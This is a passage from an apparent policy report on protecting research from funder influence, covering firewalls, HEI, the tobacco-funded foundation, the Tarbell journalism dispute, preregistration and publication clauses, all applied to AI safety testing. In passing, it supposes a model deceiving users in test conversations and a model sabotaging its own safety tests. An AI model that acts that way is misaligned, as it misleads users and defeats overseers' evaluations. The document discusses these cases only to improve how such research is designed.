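| Raising money | Fundraisers and executives | A fundraiser promises a donor a topic or an early look at results |
| Choosing projects | Researchers, or a committee that doesn't raise money | A manager drops a project because it would make a renewal awkward |
| Reviewing finished work | People who neither chose nor ran the project | The person who approved a study also judges whether it succeeded |
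| Publishing | A research director or editor who follows published rules | An executive holds a report back until after a donor meeting |

Having different people choose projects and review them helps protect against bias from pride as well as from financial interests, because people who chose a study have a reason to favor its results.

Small groups struggle to set up firewalls or independent boards. In a group of five, the founder probably raises the money and approves the reports. METR's founder wrote its fundraising appeal herself, which is normal for an organisation of its size. A small group can still ask outsiders to review its work, and it can announce a publication date before it knows the results.

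### What makes a board independent

Someone must have authority over both sides of a firewall, and in most non-profits that is the board. How well the board can protect researchers from a funder depends on who appoints its members, who can remove them and who sets its budget.

A funder that appoints a board's members rarely needs to instruct them, because it can choose people who already agree with it. Many boards avoid this by choosing their own successors, though they may then keep choosing people like themselves.

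The power to remove board members matters as much as the power to appoint them. On a board of nine members who serve three-year terms, with three terms ending each year, a funder who gained control of appointments would not have a majority until the second year's vacancies. If the funder could also dismiss members at will, it could replace a majority immediately. Meta's Oversight Board has separate trustees, who give its members some protection against such dismissal.

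A funder who can't dismiss a board can still cut its budget, though an endowment or a multi-year grant makes this harder. The board's rules also need protecting, because a funder who can rewrite them can remove the board's other safeguards.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) funds research on how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, set it up with the American car industry in 1980. According to its *HEI Sponsors* page, HEI "typically receives balanced funding" from the EPA and vehicle makers around the world. Other organisations pay for special projects.

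The two sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), the EPA and vehicle makers, usually have opposite interests. Evidence that exhaust fumes are more harmful than people thought could lead to stricter rules, which cost vehicle makers money, while evidence that they are less harmful would weaken the case for the EPA's existing rules. If the vehicle makers all stopped funding HEI over a finding, it would lose about half its budget instead of all of it. The EPA would also have reason to object if HEI toned the finding down.

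At the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies. A separate Review Committee, whose members have no part in that work, examines each final report and writes a commentary. HEI publishes the two together, so readers can see the reviewers' doubts alongside the result. HEI credits its committees with ensuring that its work is "fully impartial" (*HEI Annual Report 2025*, 2025).

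That is HEI's opinion of itself, but some findings in the same report support it. A team led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University found that local measures against traffic congestion seemed to do little to prevent adverse birth outcomes, while national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably helped. The second finding is unlikely to be one that vehicle makers seeking looser limits would have wanted.

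HEI's most famous test came from the Harvard Six Cities study. Researchers had followed adults in six American cities for more than a decade, and in 1993 they reported that death rates were higher where the air contained more fine particles, even after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied on this study, and a larger one that used American Cancer Society data, when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent re-analysis.

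HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked samples of the data against original records, such as questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the calculations. It then tried other statistical models and tested other possible explanations, including social conditions and other pollutants. A panel from the Review Committee assessed the work separately. In 2000 the team reported that both studies largely held up. It also found that the link between particles and deaths was stronger among people with less education, which the original papers had not emphasised.

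HEI published this finding even though vehicle makers had reason to hope for a different one. But the EPA had reason to be pleased, so the case shows only that HEI could disappoint one of its two main sponsors. Publishing a finding that both disliked would be a harder test. The re-analysis also used the original data, so it could not correct for people the first researchers had failed to recruit.

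The procedure could work for AI. Companies often have good privacy reasons for not releasing users' conversations. A body like HEI could choose a team to study the conversations under a confidentiality agreement and a separate panel to review its findings.

HEI's funding appeared to be continuing in 2025 and 2026, though the government's half looks less secure than before. In its 2025 report, HEI thanked its government and industry sponsors for their "sustained support". A grant record on HigherGov, a site that republishes federal spending data, describes an EPA award towards HEI's strategic plan for 2025–2030. In November 2026, HEI was taking applications for an award that gives early-career researchers three years of funding, according to its page *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports*. However, the EPA said in July 2025 that it would close its Office of Research and Development,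 the first EPA office on HEI's list of sponsors.

HEI's committees can't protect it from losing a sponsor. HEI would also have a problem if its two sponsors came to think alike. A government that wants weaker pollution rules, for example, may welcome the same findings as the vehicle makers.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017. The foundation funded research, and its stated aim was to end smoking. The company promised it $80 million a year for 12 years, according to the paper *Heated tobacco products*.

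The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World claimed that its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and pledge agreement with Philip Morris guaranteed an independent research agenda and strict protection against conflicts of interest. In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019) analysed these documents and found "multiple loopholes", particularly in the rules on conflicts of interest.

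They also listed what the foundation had not made public by July 2018. It had published no conflict-of-interest policy that its leaders could not waive. A rule that the board can waive gives the least protection when a conflict is large enough to make waiving it attractive. The foundation had also not published annual disclosure statements, salary information, its full set of signed contracts, the letters that key people exchanged before it existed, or Philip Morris's internal business case for spending $1 billion.

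Van der Eijk and colleagues argue that publishing all this would not have been enough. The foundation's president had negotiated privately with Philip Morris, its funder, and those negotiations settled both the foundation's basic purpose and who would lead it. Even a fully independent board would have started with a purpose and a president that came out of a deal with the funder.

HEI's founders also chose its purpose, so a funder's part in setting one can't be disqualifying by itself. But HEI's task was to find out how harmful vehicle emissions are, and the answer could hurt either sponsor. The foundation was supposed to promote "harm reduction", which includes moving smokers to products that Philip Morris sells, such as heated tobacco. Research could find that these products work badly, but the foundation's purpose favoured the conclusion that they work well.

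Many health organisations refused to work with the foundation rather than wait to see whether it kept its promises. In January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the US and Canada said their schools would not work with it. In 2019, the World Health Organization also turned down a proposal to collaborate and urged governments to do the same, according to *Public health round-up*, a news summary. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a paper on the international tobacco treaty, attributes this rejection entirely to the foundation's funding and its position as a proxy for the industry, rather than to its arguments.

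Rejecting research because of who paid for it can mean losing useful findings, such as which less harmful products might benefit some smokers who can't quit. The boycott may also have made the foundation's research worse, because the scientists who cared most about independence were the least likely to apply. A funder can end up with sympathetic researchers this way even if it treats every application fairly.

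Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, compared the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with a list of methods that companies have used to influence science. They found "marked similarities", including research friendly to the tobacco industry. The comparison is useful but not neutral. They come from the University of Bath, whose tobacco researchers also run a critical web page about the foundation, Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. Using a list of industry tactics also makes it easier to notice behaviour that fits than behaviour that doesn't. *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021), an opinion article in the BMJ, called the foundation "even less independent" of its funder than before.

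The 12-year arrangement lasted about six years. In 2023 Philip Morris and the foundation ended the pledge agreement with a final payment, and in 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would no longer take tobacco money. This made it more independent of Philip Morris's future decisions, but it still had the company's past money to spend and still had to win over the health organisations that had refused to deal with it.

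### The newsroom wall

Newspapers have long kept a firewall between their advertising and editorial staff because advertisers pay for much of the journalism that might embarrass them. The advertising department doesn't promise favourable coverage or see articles before publication. Editors choose stories without asking who has bought an advertisement, and reporters don't sell advertising. Usually the only person in charge of both sides is the publisher, who is responsible for the paper's profits as well as its reputation.

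The firewall between the newsroom and the business side of the Los Angeles Times failed in 1999. That October, the paper devoted an issue of its Sunday magazine to the Staples Center, a new sports arena. Its business managers had agreed to split the issue's advertising profits with the arena. The publisher, Kathryn Downing, knew about the deal, but the journalists who wrote and edited the issue did not. Mark Willes, who ran the paper's parent company, had spent years encouraging editors and business staff to work more closely together.

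When the deal became public, journalists at the paper protested, Downing apologised, and the Times published a long investigation of itself. The journalists had worked honestly, and no one had told them to praise the arena, but readers had no reason to believe this. The wall had kept the writers from learning about the deal, which they would have wanted to disclose.

Non-profit newsrooms face the same problem with donors. The Institute for Nonprofit News' *Membership Standards* require every member to publish a policy on editorial independence. The association also looks at whether members write that policy into their agreements with donors. Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, uses the association's wording in *Our Editorial Independence Policy*. That wording promises a firewall between coverage decisions and "sources of all revenue" and gives donors no right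 to review articles.

A research group could copy most of this. Writing the policy into the grant agreement is especially useful, because a donor who signs it can't later claim to have expected a say. The *Gift Acceptance Policy* of the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, adds a rule about timing. The Center set its priorities through strategic planning before it looked for money to pay for them, and it took no commissions from funders. A group that raises money in this order can still carry out only the parts of its plan that donors like, but outsiders can compare the plan with the projects that went ahead.

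Disclosure also helps people inside an organisation. Jessica Huseman, the editorial director of the non-profit news site Votebeat, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters who notice an out-of-character article should be able to check the donor list for a large new donation from someone with an interest in it. Researchers who don't know who funds their work may feel freer, but they can't check for this kind of influence.

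### The Tarbell Center dispute

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays them to cover AI at established news organisations. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows take a three-month course and then spend nine months in a newsroom, usually on a salary of $75,000 to $120,000. TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review have hosted fellows.

In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the reporter's funding. Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story. NBC kept the story up and added a disclosure.

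Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records a $150,000 grant for a different programme, which pays established journalists to report on "current & future harms from AI". The grant probably paid none of the fellow's salary, though it may have freed up other money that did. It was under 1% of the $26 million that Tarbell had received by October 2026, according to the grant records in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Coefficient Giving had supplied 89% of that total, which gives Tarbell a donor concentration index of about 0.8, equivalent to having 1.25 equal donors.

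NBC followed a common rule by disclosing a funder that appeared in the story. Tarbell could easily survive without that funder, the Future of Life Institute, but would struggle without Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is linked to OpenAI's rival Anthropic through Moskovitz and Tuna's donated stake, and a reader of a critical story about OpenAI might reasonably care more about that link than the one NBC disclosed.

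Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. This is a standard arrangement; Report for America's *Fundraising Guidelines*, for example, also leave editorial control with the newsrooms that host its reporters. Tani found that fellows had written positive stories about AI and others that criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he reported no case of Tarbell interfering with an article.

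However, the firewall begins only after Tarbell has chosen the fellows. Tarbell designs the course and interviews applicants first, and newsrooms then interview those who remain. The Washington Examiner's critical article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell's assurance that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Even if Tarbell keeps to this, people who apply for a year of AI reporting probably think that AI matters a lot. Newsrooms that get a cheap AI reporter will also publish more about AI than they otherwise would. Donors can therefore influence which subjects get covered without reading a draft.

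OpenAI also funds news organisations. It and Microsoft paid for a $10 million programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). The Lenfest Institute (2025) later added five more organisations, including the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The programme helps publishers use AI in their businesses rather than paying for reporting on AI, so it has less direct influence over coverage. But a publisher that depends on OpenAI's money has a reason to worry about offending it.

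Tani thought editors should be cautious about reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work. He also asked an expert on non-profit media ethics for an opinion, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Tarbell has since expanded, promising $10 million in October 2026 for AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast distributed by NPR, the American public radio network, and NPR would separately receive $250,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

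NPR's AI podcast *Machine Gods* has a much thinner firewall than most of NPR's work. The hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, own the show and read its advertisements themselves, and many of the sponsors sell AI or related products. In NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026), NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, reports that NPR agreed to this because advertisers pay more when hosts read the ads. Listeners trust the hosts, so advertisers are paying for some of the trust that a firewall exists to protect. McBride also found that NPR's editors don't review the show unless an excerpt airs on one of its radio news programmes.

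Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which Newton discloses to listeners. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, has a stricter rule. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars reporters from directly covering an AI company where their spouse works and requires them to disclose the conflict when they write about its competitors. It also bars staff from owning shares in individual companies they cover or in funds that focus on AI. Tarbell could have made similar rules a condition of its grants, but a funder that sets conditions on how journalists work has started to cross the firewall. Disclosure is probably the most it can safely require.

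### Tests for a real firewall

Outsiders can use these cases to check a research group's claim that it has a firewall:

- Find the lowest-ranking person who is responsible for both the money and the findings. At the Los Angeles Times it was the publisher, and nobody above her stopped the deal. A group needs a board or outside reviewer who can overrule that person.
- Ask who wrote the group's purpose and chose its first leader. If a funder did both, as critics say Philip Morris did, later appointments won't fully undo it.
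- Compare the people who choose studies with the people who review them. At HEI they sit on separate committees, and the reviewers' comments are public.
- Read the conflict-of-interest policy for exceptions, and check who can grant them. The agreements with major funders should be public too, and should deny them any right of review.
- Look at who would be angry about an unwelcome result, and what share of the budget they supply. HEI's sponsors have usually wanted different answers. Tarbell gets most of its money from one.
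- Check who picks the people before the firewall starts to protect them, as Tarbell does with its fellows.
- Look for a published finding that cost a major funder something. A group that has existed for ten years without one may have been lucky, or may have a firewall that no one has tested.

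## Preregistration and registered reports

A firewall controls who makes decisions about a study, but the researchers behind it usually know who pays them. They can adjust an analysis after seeing a disappointing result, even if no donor has spoken to them. Preregistration and registered reports make this harder because researchers must commit to a plan before they have any results.

### How preregistration works

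Suppose the group studying deception preregisters its test. Before running any conversations, the researchers write down which version of the model they will test, how many conversations they will run and what counts as deception, including whether a misleading silence does. Their primary outcome, the single result that will answer their question, is the share of conversations with a deceptive answer. They set the limit for a pass at 1%, choose a statistical test and explain when they would discard a conversation, for example if the model returned an error. Then they upload the plan to a public registry, which dates it and keeps the original if they amend it later.

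After the test, the researchers report the primary outcome, whatever the result. They can change the plan or add analyses, but they must declare the changes and label the added analyses as exploratory, meaning that these analyses suggest ideas for later studies to test.

If the model fails, the company might ask the researchers to use a limit of 5%, or to count only outright lies. Preregistration doesn't prevent such changes, but it lets readers detect them by comparing the article with the registered plan.

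### How a registered report works

For a registered report, researchers send a journal their question and methods before collecting data. Reviewers criticise the design, and the researchers revise it. The journal then gives what *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021) calls "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. After the study, the reviewers check that the researchers followed it.

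Reviewers of a registered report see the design while it can still change, so they could object to a 5% limit or to short, blunt questions that rarely reveal deception. Researchers commonly excuse not publishing a null result (one showing no significant effect) by saying that no journal would want it, and the journal's promise to publish whatever the results removes that excuse.

| Sponsor's tactic | Preregistration | Registered report |
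|---|---|---|
| Change the main outcome after seeing the results | Readers can spot the change if they check the plan | Reviewers compare the article with the plan before publication |
| Drop an unwelcome analysis | Readers can see that it is missing | Reviewers can insist on it |
| Bury a null result | The plan stays public, so outsiders can ask where the results are | The journal has agreed to publish, but the authors can still withdraw |
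| Choose a design that is likely to reassure | No protection, though critics can see the design | Reviewers can object before the study starts |
| Run the study privately, then register the version that worked | No protection | Little protection unless reviewers demand new data |

Neither procedure overrides a contract that lets the sponsor veto publication.

### The arithmetic of many outcomes

A sponsor who can pick the outcome afterwards can often find a good result by luck. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers count a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Each outcome then has a 5% chance of looking significant and a 95% chance of not doing so. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result is:

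*1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.60 = 40%*

With twenty, it is:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 64%*

Some of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. If half of them do, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a false result in the sponsor's favour, and the chance of at least one is 22% with ten outcomes and 40% with twenty. Outcomes in real studies tend to move together, as blood pressure and strokes do, which lowers these figures. If all ten outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of a significant result in either direction would be 5%.

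An AI company could benefit in the same way. If it compared a new model with an old one on twenty independent measures of deception, and the two were equally deceptive, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one measure on which the new model was significantly more honest. It could then publish only that result.

Researchers who test several outcomes can limit false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005, and the chance of any false positive falls to 4.9%. Readers can check this correction only if they know how many outcomes were tested, which a registered plan records.

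A sponsor that runs twenty studies of a useless product, each with one outcome, has a 64% chance of at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. It can publish only that study, but if it had to register all twenty, outsiders could see how many were unpublished.

Sponsors of AI safety research often want a null result, because finding no sign of danger is good news for the company. A small study can produce one, even if it measures a single outcome. A model that deceives users in 1% of conversations has about a 60% chance of giving no deceptive answer in a test of 50 conversations. In a test of a thousand, the chance is less than one in 20,000. Preregistration makes the size of the test public but doesn't ensure that it is large enough. Registered reports are more useful because reviewers can ask for a bigger test before it starts.

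### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and artery disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

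Kaplan and Irvin checked whether something else could explain the drop. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. In 12 of the later trials, a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one improved significantly. Without a registered primary outcome, the trial researchers could have presented those improvements as their main finding, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

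The study can't show that registration caused the drop. Because registration covered every later trial and no earlier one, anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and that the institute had become more involved in running its trials. They also warn that their findings may not apply to industry-sponsored trials, which matter most for judging a safeguard against funders' influence.

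Another problem is that 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so their researchers could not have registered there before starting. The researchers may have committed to their outcomes early in internal plans, but then those plans would explain some of the effect attributed to registration.

### Positive results in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The evidence supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but in only 44% of the registered reports.

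A 96% confirmation rate is hard to believe. Researchers often design studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis in those articles had been true, only about 80% of such studies should have confirmed theirs. Journals must have been rejecting null results, or researchers must have been withholding them or finding ways to report positive results instead.

The format's contribution to the gap is harder to determine. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias, fewer false positives or both a plausible explanation. But researchers chose the format themselves, and a promise to publish is most valuable to those who expect a disappointing result, so registered reports may test more doubtful hypotheses. Few psychology studies have a sponsor with money at stake, so the comparison is better evidence about researchers' own incentives than about pressure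 from funders.

### Do researchers keep to the plan?

A registered plan is only useful if someone compares it with the article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked whether each article reported the outcomes specified before the trial began, and accepted any change that the trial's researchers had declared.

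The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals to correct 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected every letter they received. Some editors defended the practice. The New England Journal of Medicine said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

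The project did not examine motives, so it can't show that sponsors caused any of the switches. Some may have been careless, and others may have had good reasons that the authors didn't mention. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials in studies that checked for this effect.

Psychologists also depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. About 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of one, for example from predicting an increase to predicting a decrease. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, point out that keeping to a plan isn't always possible or even desirable. But readers who don't check the plan rely on the authors to disclose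 changes.

Checking a trial took Goldacre's team one to seven hours. Few readers will spend that long, but a journal, a donor or the manager of a pooled fund could easily pay for the check. Registered reports make it part of peer review.

### Do results appear on time?

A registry can also reveal studies whose results were never reported. In the US, sponsors of many drug and medical device trials must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year after the main data collection ends. The National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that this applies to both positive and negative results, whether or not the product goes on sale.

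DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. The regulator could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

After adjusting for other differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting results on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside government. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reported on time. Companies may still have withheld unfavourable results, because the study counted only whether results appeared. Overdue company trials were also more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

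In March 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for more than 3,000 trials, of the rules on disclosing trial results. Its analysis had found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials most likely to be subject to them, according to *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (RTTNews, 2026). Stronger action has been rare. The agency's latest formal letters, in October, went to two companies, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

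Even a rule with little enforcement may help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers posted summary results for 46% of 1,091 university trials, while earlier research put the figure at 77% for trials under federal rules. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Of the Californian trials, 19% had reported no results of any kind five years after ending.

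Nobody could calculate these percentages without a registry. AI has no equivalent to ClinicalTrials.gov, so no one can say what share of the safety tests that AI companies run or pay for never become public.

### Preregistration in AI research

*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration and argues that they should. It also cites survey evidence that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers recommend it overall. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that authors at least disclose whether they preregistered a study and, if they didn't, explain why. It also recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations (combinations of model, prompt and settings) the authors tried.

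That question matters because an AI researcher can often try another prompt in minutes, while a drug company needs years to run another trial. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, eleven attempts have a 43% chance of producing at least one.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to rule out private trial runs by preregistering an experiment for models that have not yet been released. The researchers first tried eleven configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their full method and a rule for deciding which future models would count. Six eligible models came out afterwards. The researchers had committed to treating the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test, and they reported the other five as exploratory follow-ups.

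Preregistering a test on a model that doesn't exist yet prevents researchers from trying the test on that model first. This safeguard is weaker when the study's sponsor also builds the model, because the sponsor has access to it long before the public does. The company could run the registered test in private and then adjust the model before release.

It also matters when a plan was registered. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, lists its departures from its preregistered plan. It reports that the researchers registered the plan before they posted the paper online. That is a weaker guarantee than registering it before they saw any data, which stops researchers from fitting the plan to the results.

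Developers' own safety reports are a harder case, because the company runs the test, interprets the results and publishes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. To get full credit, a report must also state whether the developer committed to those interpretations in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. If a company had declared that a score above 60% would mean its model was dangerous, it couldn't quietly decide after a score of 65% that the test had been too easy.

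Preregistered evaluations are becoming easier to find and now have a dedicated protocol, Prep-eval, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. Registered reports still seem rare in AI research.

### A laboratory trial with AI industry funding

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

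The registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.759). An unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

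The trial's registration was fairly sound. The researchers registered the trial before participants started work, and a detailed analysis plan after the start but before they learned who had used AI. The plan replaced their original statistical test, which is unreliable when very few people succeed. After the trial ended, they also cut the pass mark for the virus production task to a fifth of its original level. They didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't easily have picked changes to favour one side, and the paper discloses all the changes.

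Registration mattered because the data could support very different claims. An AI company could have cited the 5.2% and 6.6%, while a campaigner could have cited the cell culture task, which 80% of regular attenders with AI completed, compared with 63% of those without it (p = 0.025). Readers can see that the first comparison was the registered primary outcome. The cell culture task was a planned secondary outcome, and counting only regular attenders was a supporting analysis.

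But the test of the primary outcome was weak. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and far fewer did. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is poor evidence that the models were safe.

The funders were the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The AI companies behind the Frontier Model Forum had an interest in a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, but the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues also thank staff from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for help with design and operations.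 Some of that help was probably necessary, since participants used models without the usual safety filters.

Registration made the trial harder to suppress, but it could not protect the design from influence, because a registered plan records what the researchers and their advisers agreed. One of the two senior authors is from METR, which refuses company money, yet the companies' industry body helps to fund the study.

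### Where the procedures fit badly

Preregistration doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing the question, and a study of an unimportant question doesn't threaten the sponsor even if it is perfectly registered. Preregistration also faces problems in AI research that it doesn't face in drug trials.

Publishing a study's plan in advance can spoil an AI test, though not a drug trial. If the deception study's plan listed all thousand conversations, the company could train its model to handle them. The researchers could instead deposit the conversations with a third party, as STREAM allows for interpretations, and publish them after the test. They would also need to confirm that the company hadn't changed the model in the meantime.

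New AI models come out faster than researchers can complete trials. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the set of models that Hong and colleagues were testing changed during the trial. By the time they published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A registered report would have added a round of review before the trial began. Journals could reduce this delay by accepting a standing plan once and letting researchers apply it to each new model, much as the researchers who preregistered for future models did.

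Some of the most useful safety work is exploratory. METR and Redwood Research could not have known in advance which behaviour to look for in their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers with more time can explore first and then confirm what they find. The deception group could search 500 of its conversations for anything odd, register a precise prediction, and test it on the other 500. A rare behaviour is less likely to appear in either half than in the full set, but the group can often write more conversations easily.

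Companies could also use preregistration to dismiss inconvenient findings. If researchers unexpectedly find a model sabotaging its own safety tests, the company can object that they never registered that outcome. The objection is fair when the evidence is one significant p-value among twenty, but much weaker when the researchers recorded what the model did and other people can reproduce the behavior. Researchers should publish such a finding at once, label it as exploratory, and register a test of how often it happens.

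## Publication rights in research contracts

Readers can compare a study with its registered plan only if the results are published. Researchers who have signed away the right to publish may have to keep their results private, however carefully they planned the study. They usually agree to such terms at the start, when they need the money and don't expect a disagreement. Medical researchers learned how harmful such terms can be through several disputes with drug companies.

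### Disputes over drug trials

Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the brand-name thyroid drug Synthroid with generic versions in a study that Synthroid's maker funded. She found that Synthroid was no more effective. Her contract required the company's written consent for publication, and Boots Pharmaceuticals, which owned the brand by then, tried to stop her from publishing. Dong withdrew an article that a leading journal had already accepted, and it did not appear until 1997. In the meantime, patients and insurers had less reason to switch to the cheaper versions.

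Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, ran trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from people who need regular blood transfusions. The drug company Apotex supported the trials. In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients and wanted to warn them. Apotex disputed her reading of the data, ended the trials and threatened to sue her if she disclosed the risk. Regulators in Europe and the US later approved the drug, but patients needed to hear about the possible risk before anyone could know whether she was right.

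The University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals responded by prohibiting contracts that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results", according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. Most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that allow only limited publication delays, usually of less than six months. Sponsors can use that time to protect their own confidential information and prepare patent applications.

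A better contract helped UCSF in its dispute over Remune, an experimental AIDS vaccine. After a trial went badly, the researchers refused to let the vaccine's developer, Immune Response, insert its own statistical analyses into their article. The company told them not to publish and withheld some of the data. They published anyway, and in September 2000 the company filed a $7 million legal action against the university. The case ended after the university argued in a counterclaim that the contract allowed the researchers to publish. The contract didn't prevent the legal action or get the researchers the missing data, but it gave the university a strong defense.

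### The clauses that matter

Suppose an AI company agrees to fund the deception study. The wording below shows how each part of the contract could protect or restrict the researchers.

| Clause | Protective wording | Restrictive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The researchers own the study data and may use and share all of it, except the trade secrets listed in Annex A. | All data belongs to the company, which will share what it considers necessary. |
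| Analysis | The researchers will analyse the full data. The company may publish its own analysis separately. | The company will analyse the data and send the researchers a summary. |
| Review | The company may comment once, within 30 days. The researchers need not accept its comments. | The researchers will revise each draft until the company is satisfied. |
| Removal | The company may remove only the information listed in Annex A. The report will mark every removal. | The company may remove anything it regards as confidential. |
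| Decision to publish | The researchers alone decide whether, when and where to publish. | The researchers will not publish without the company's written consent. |
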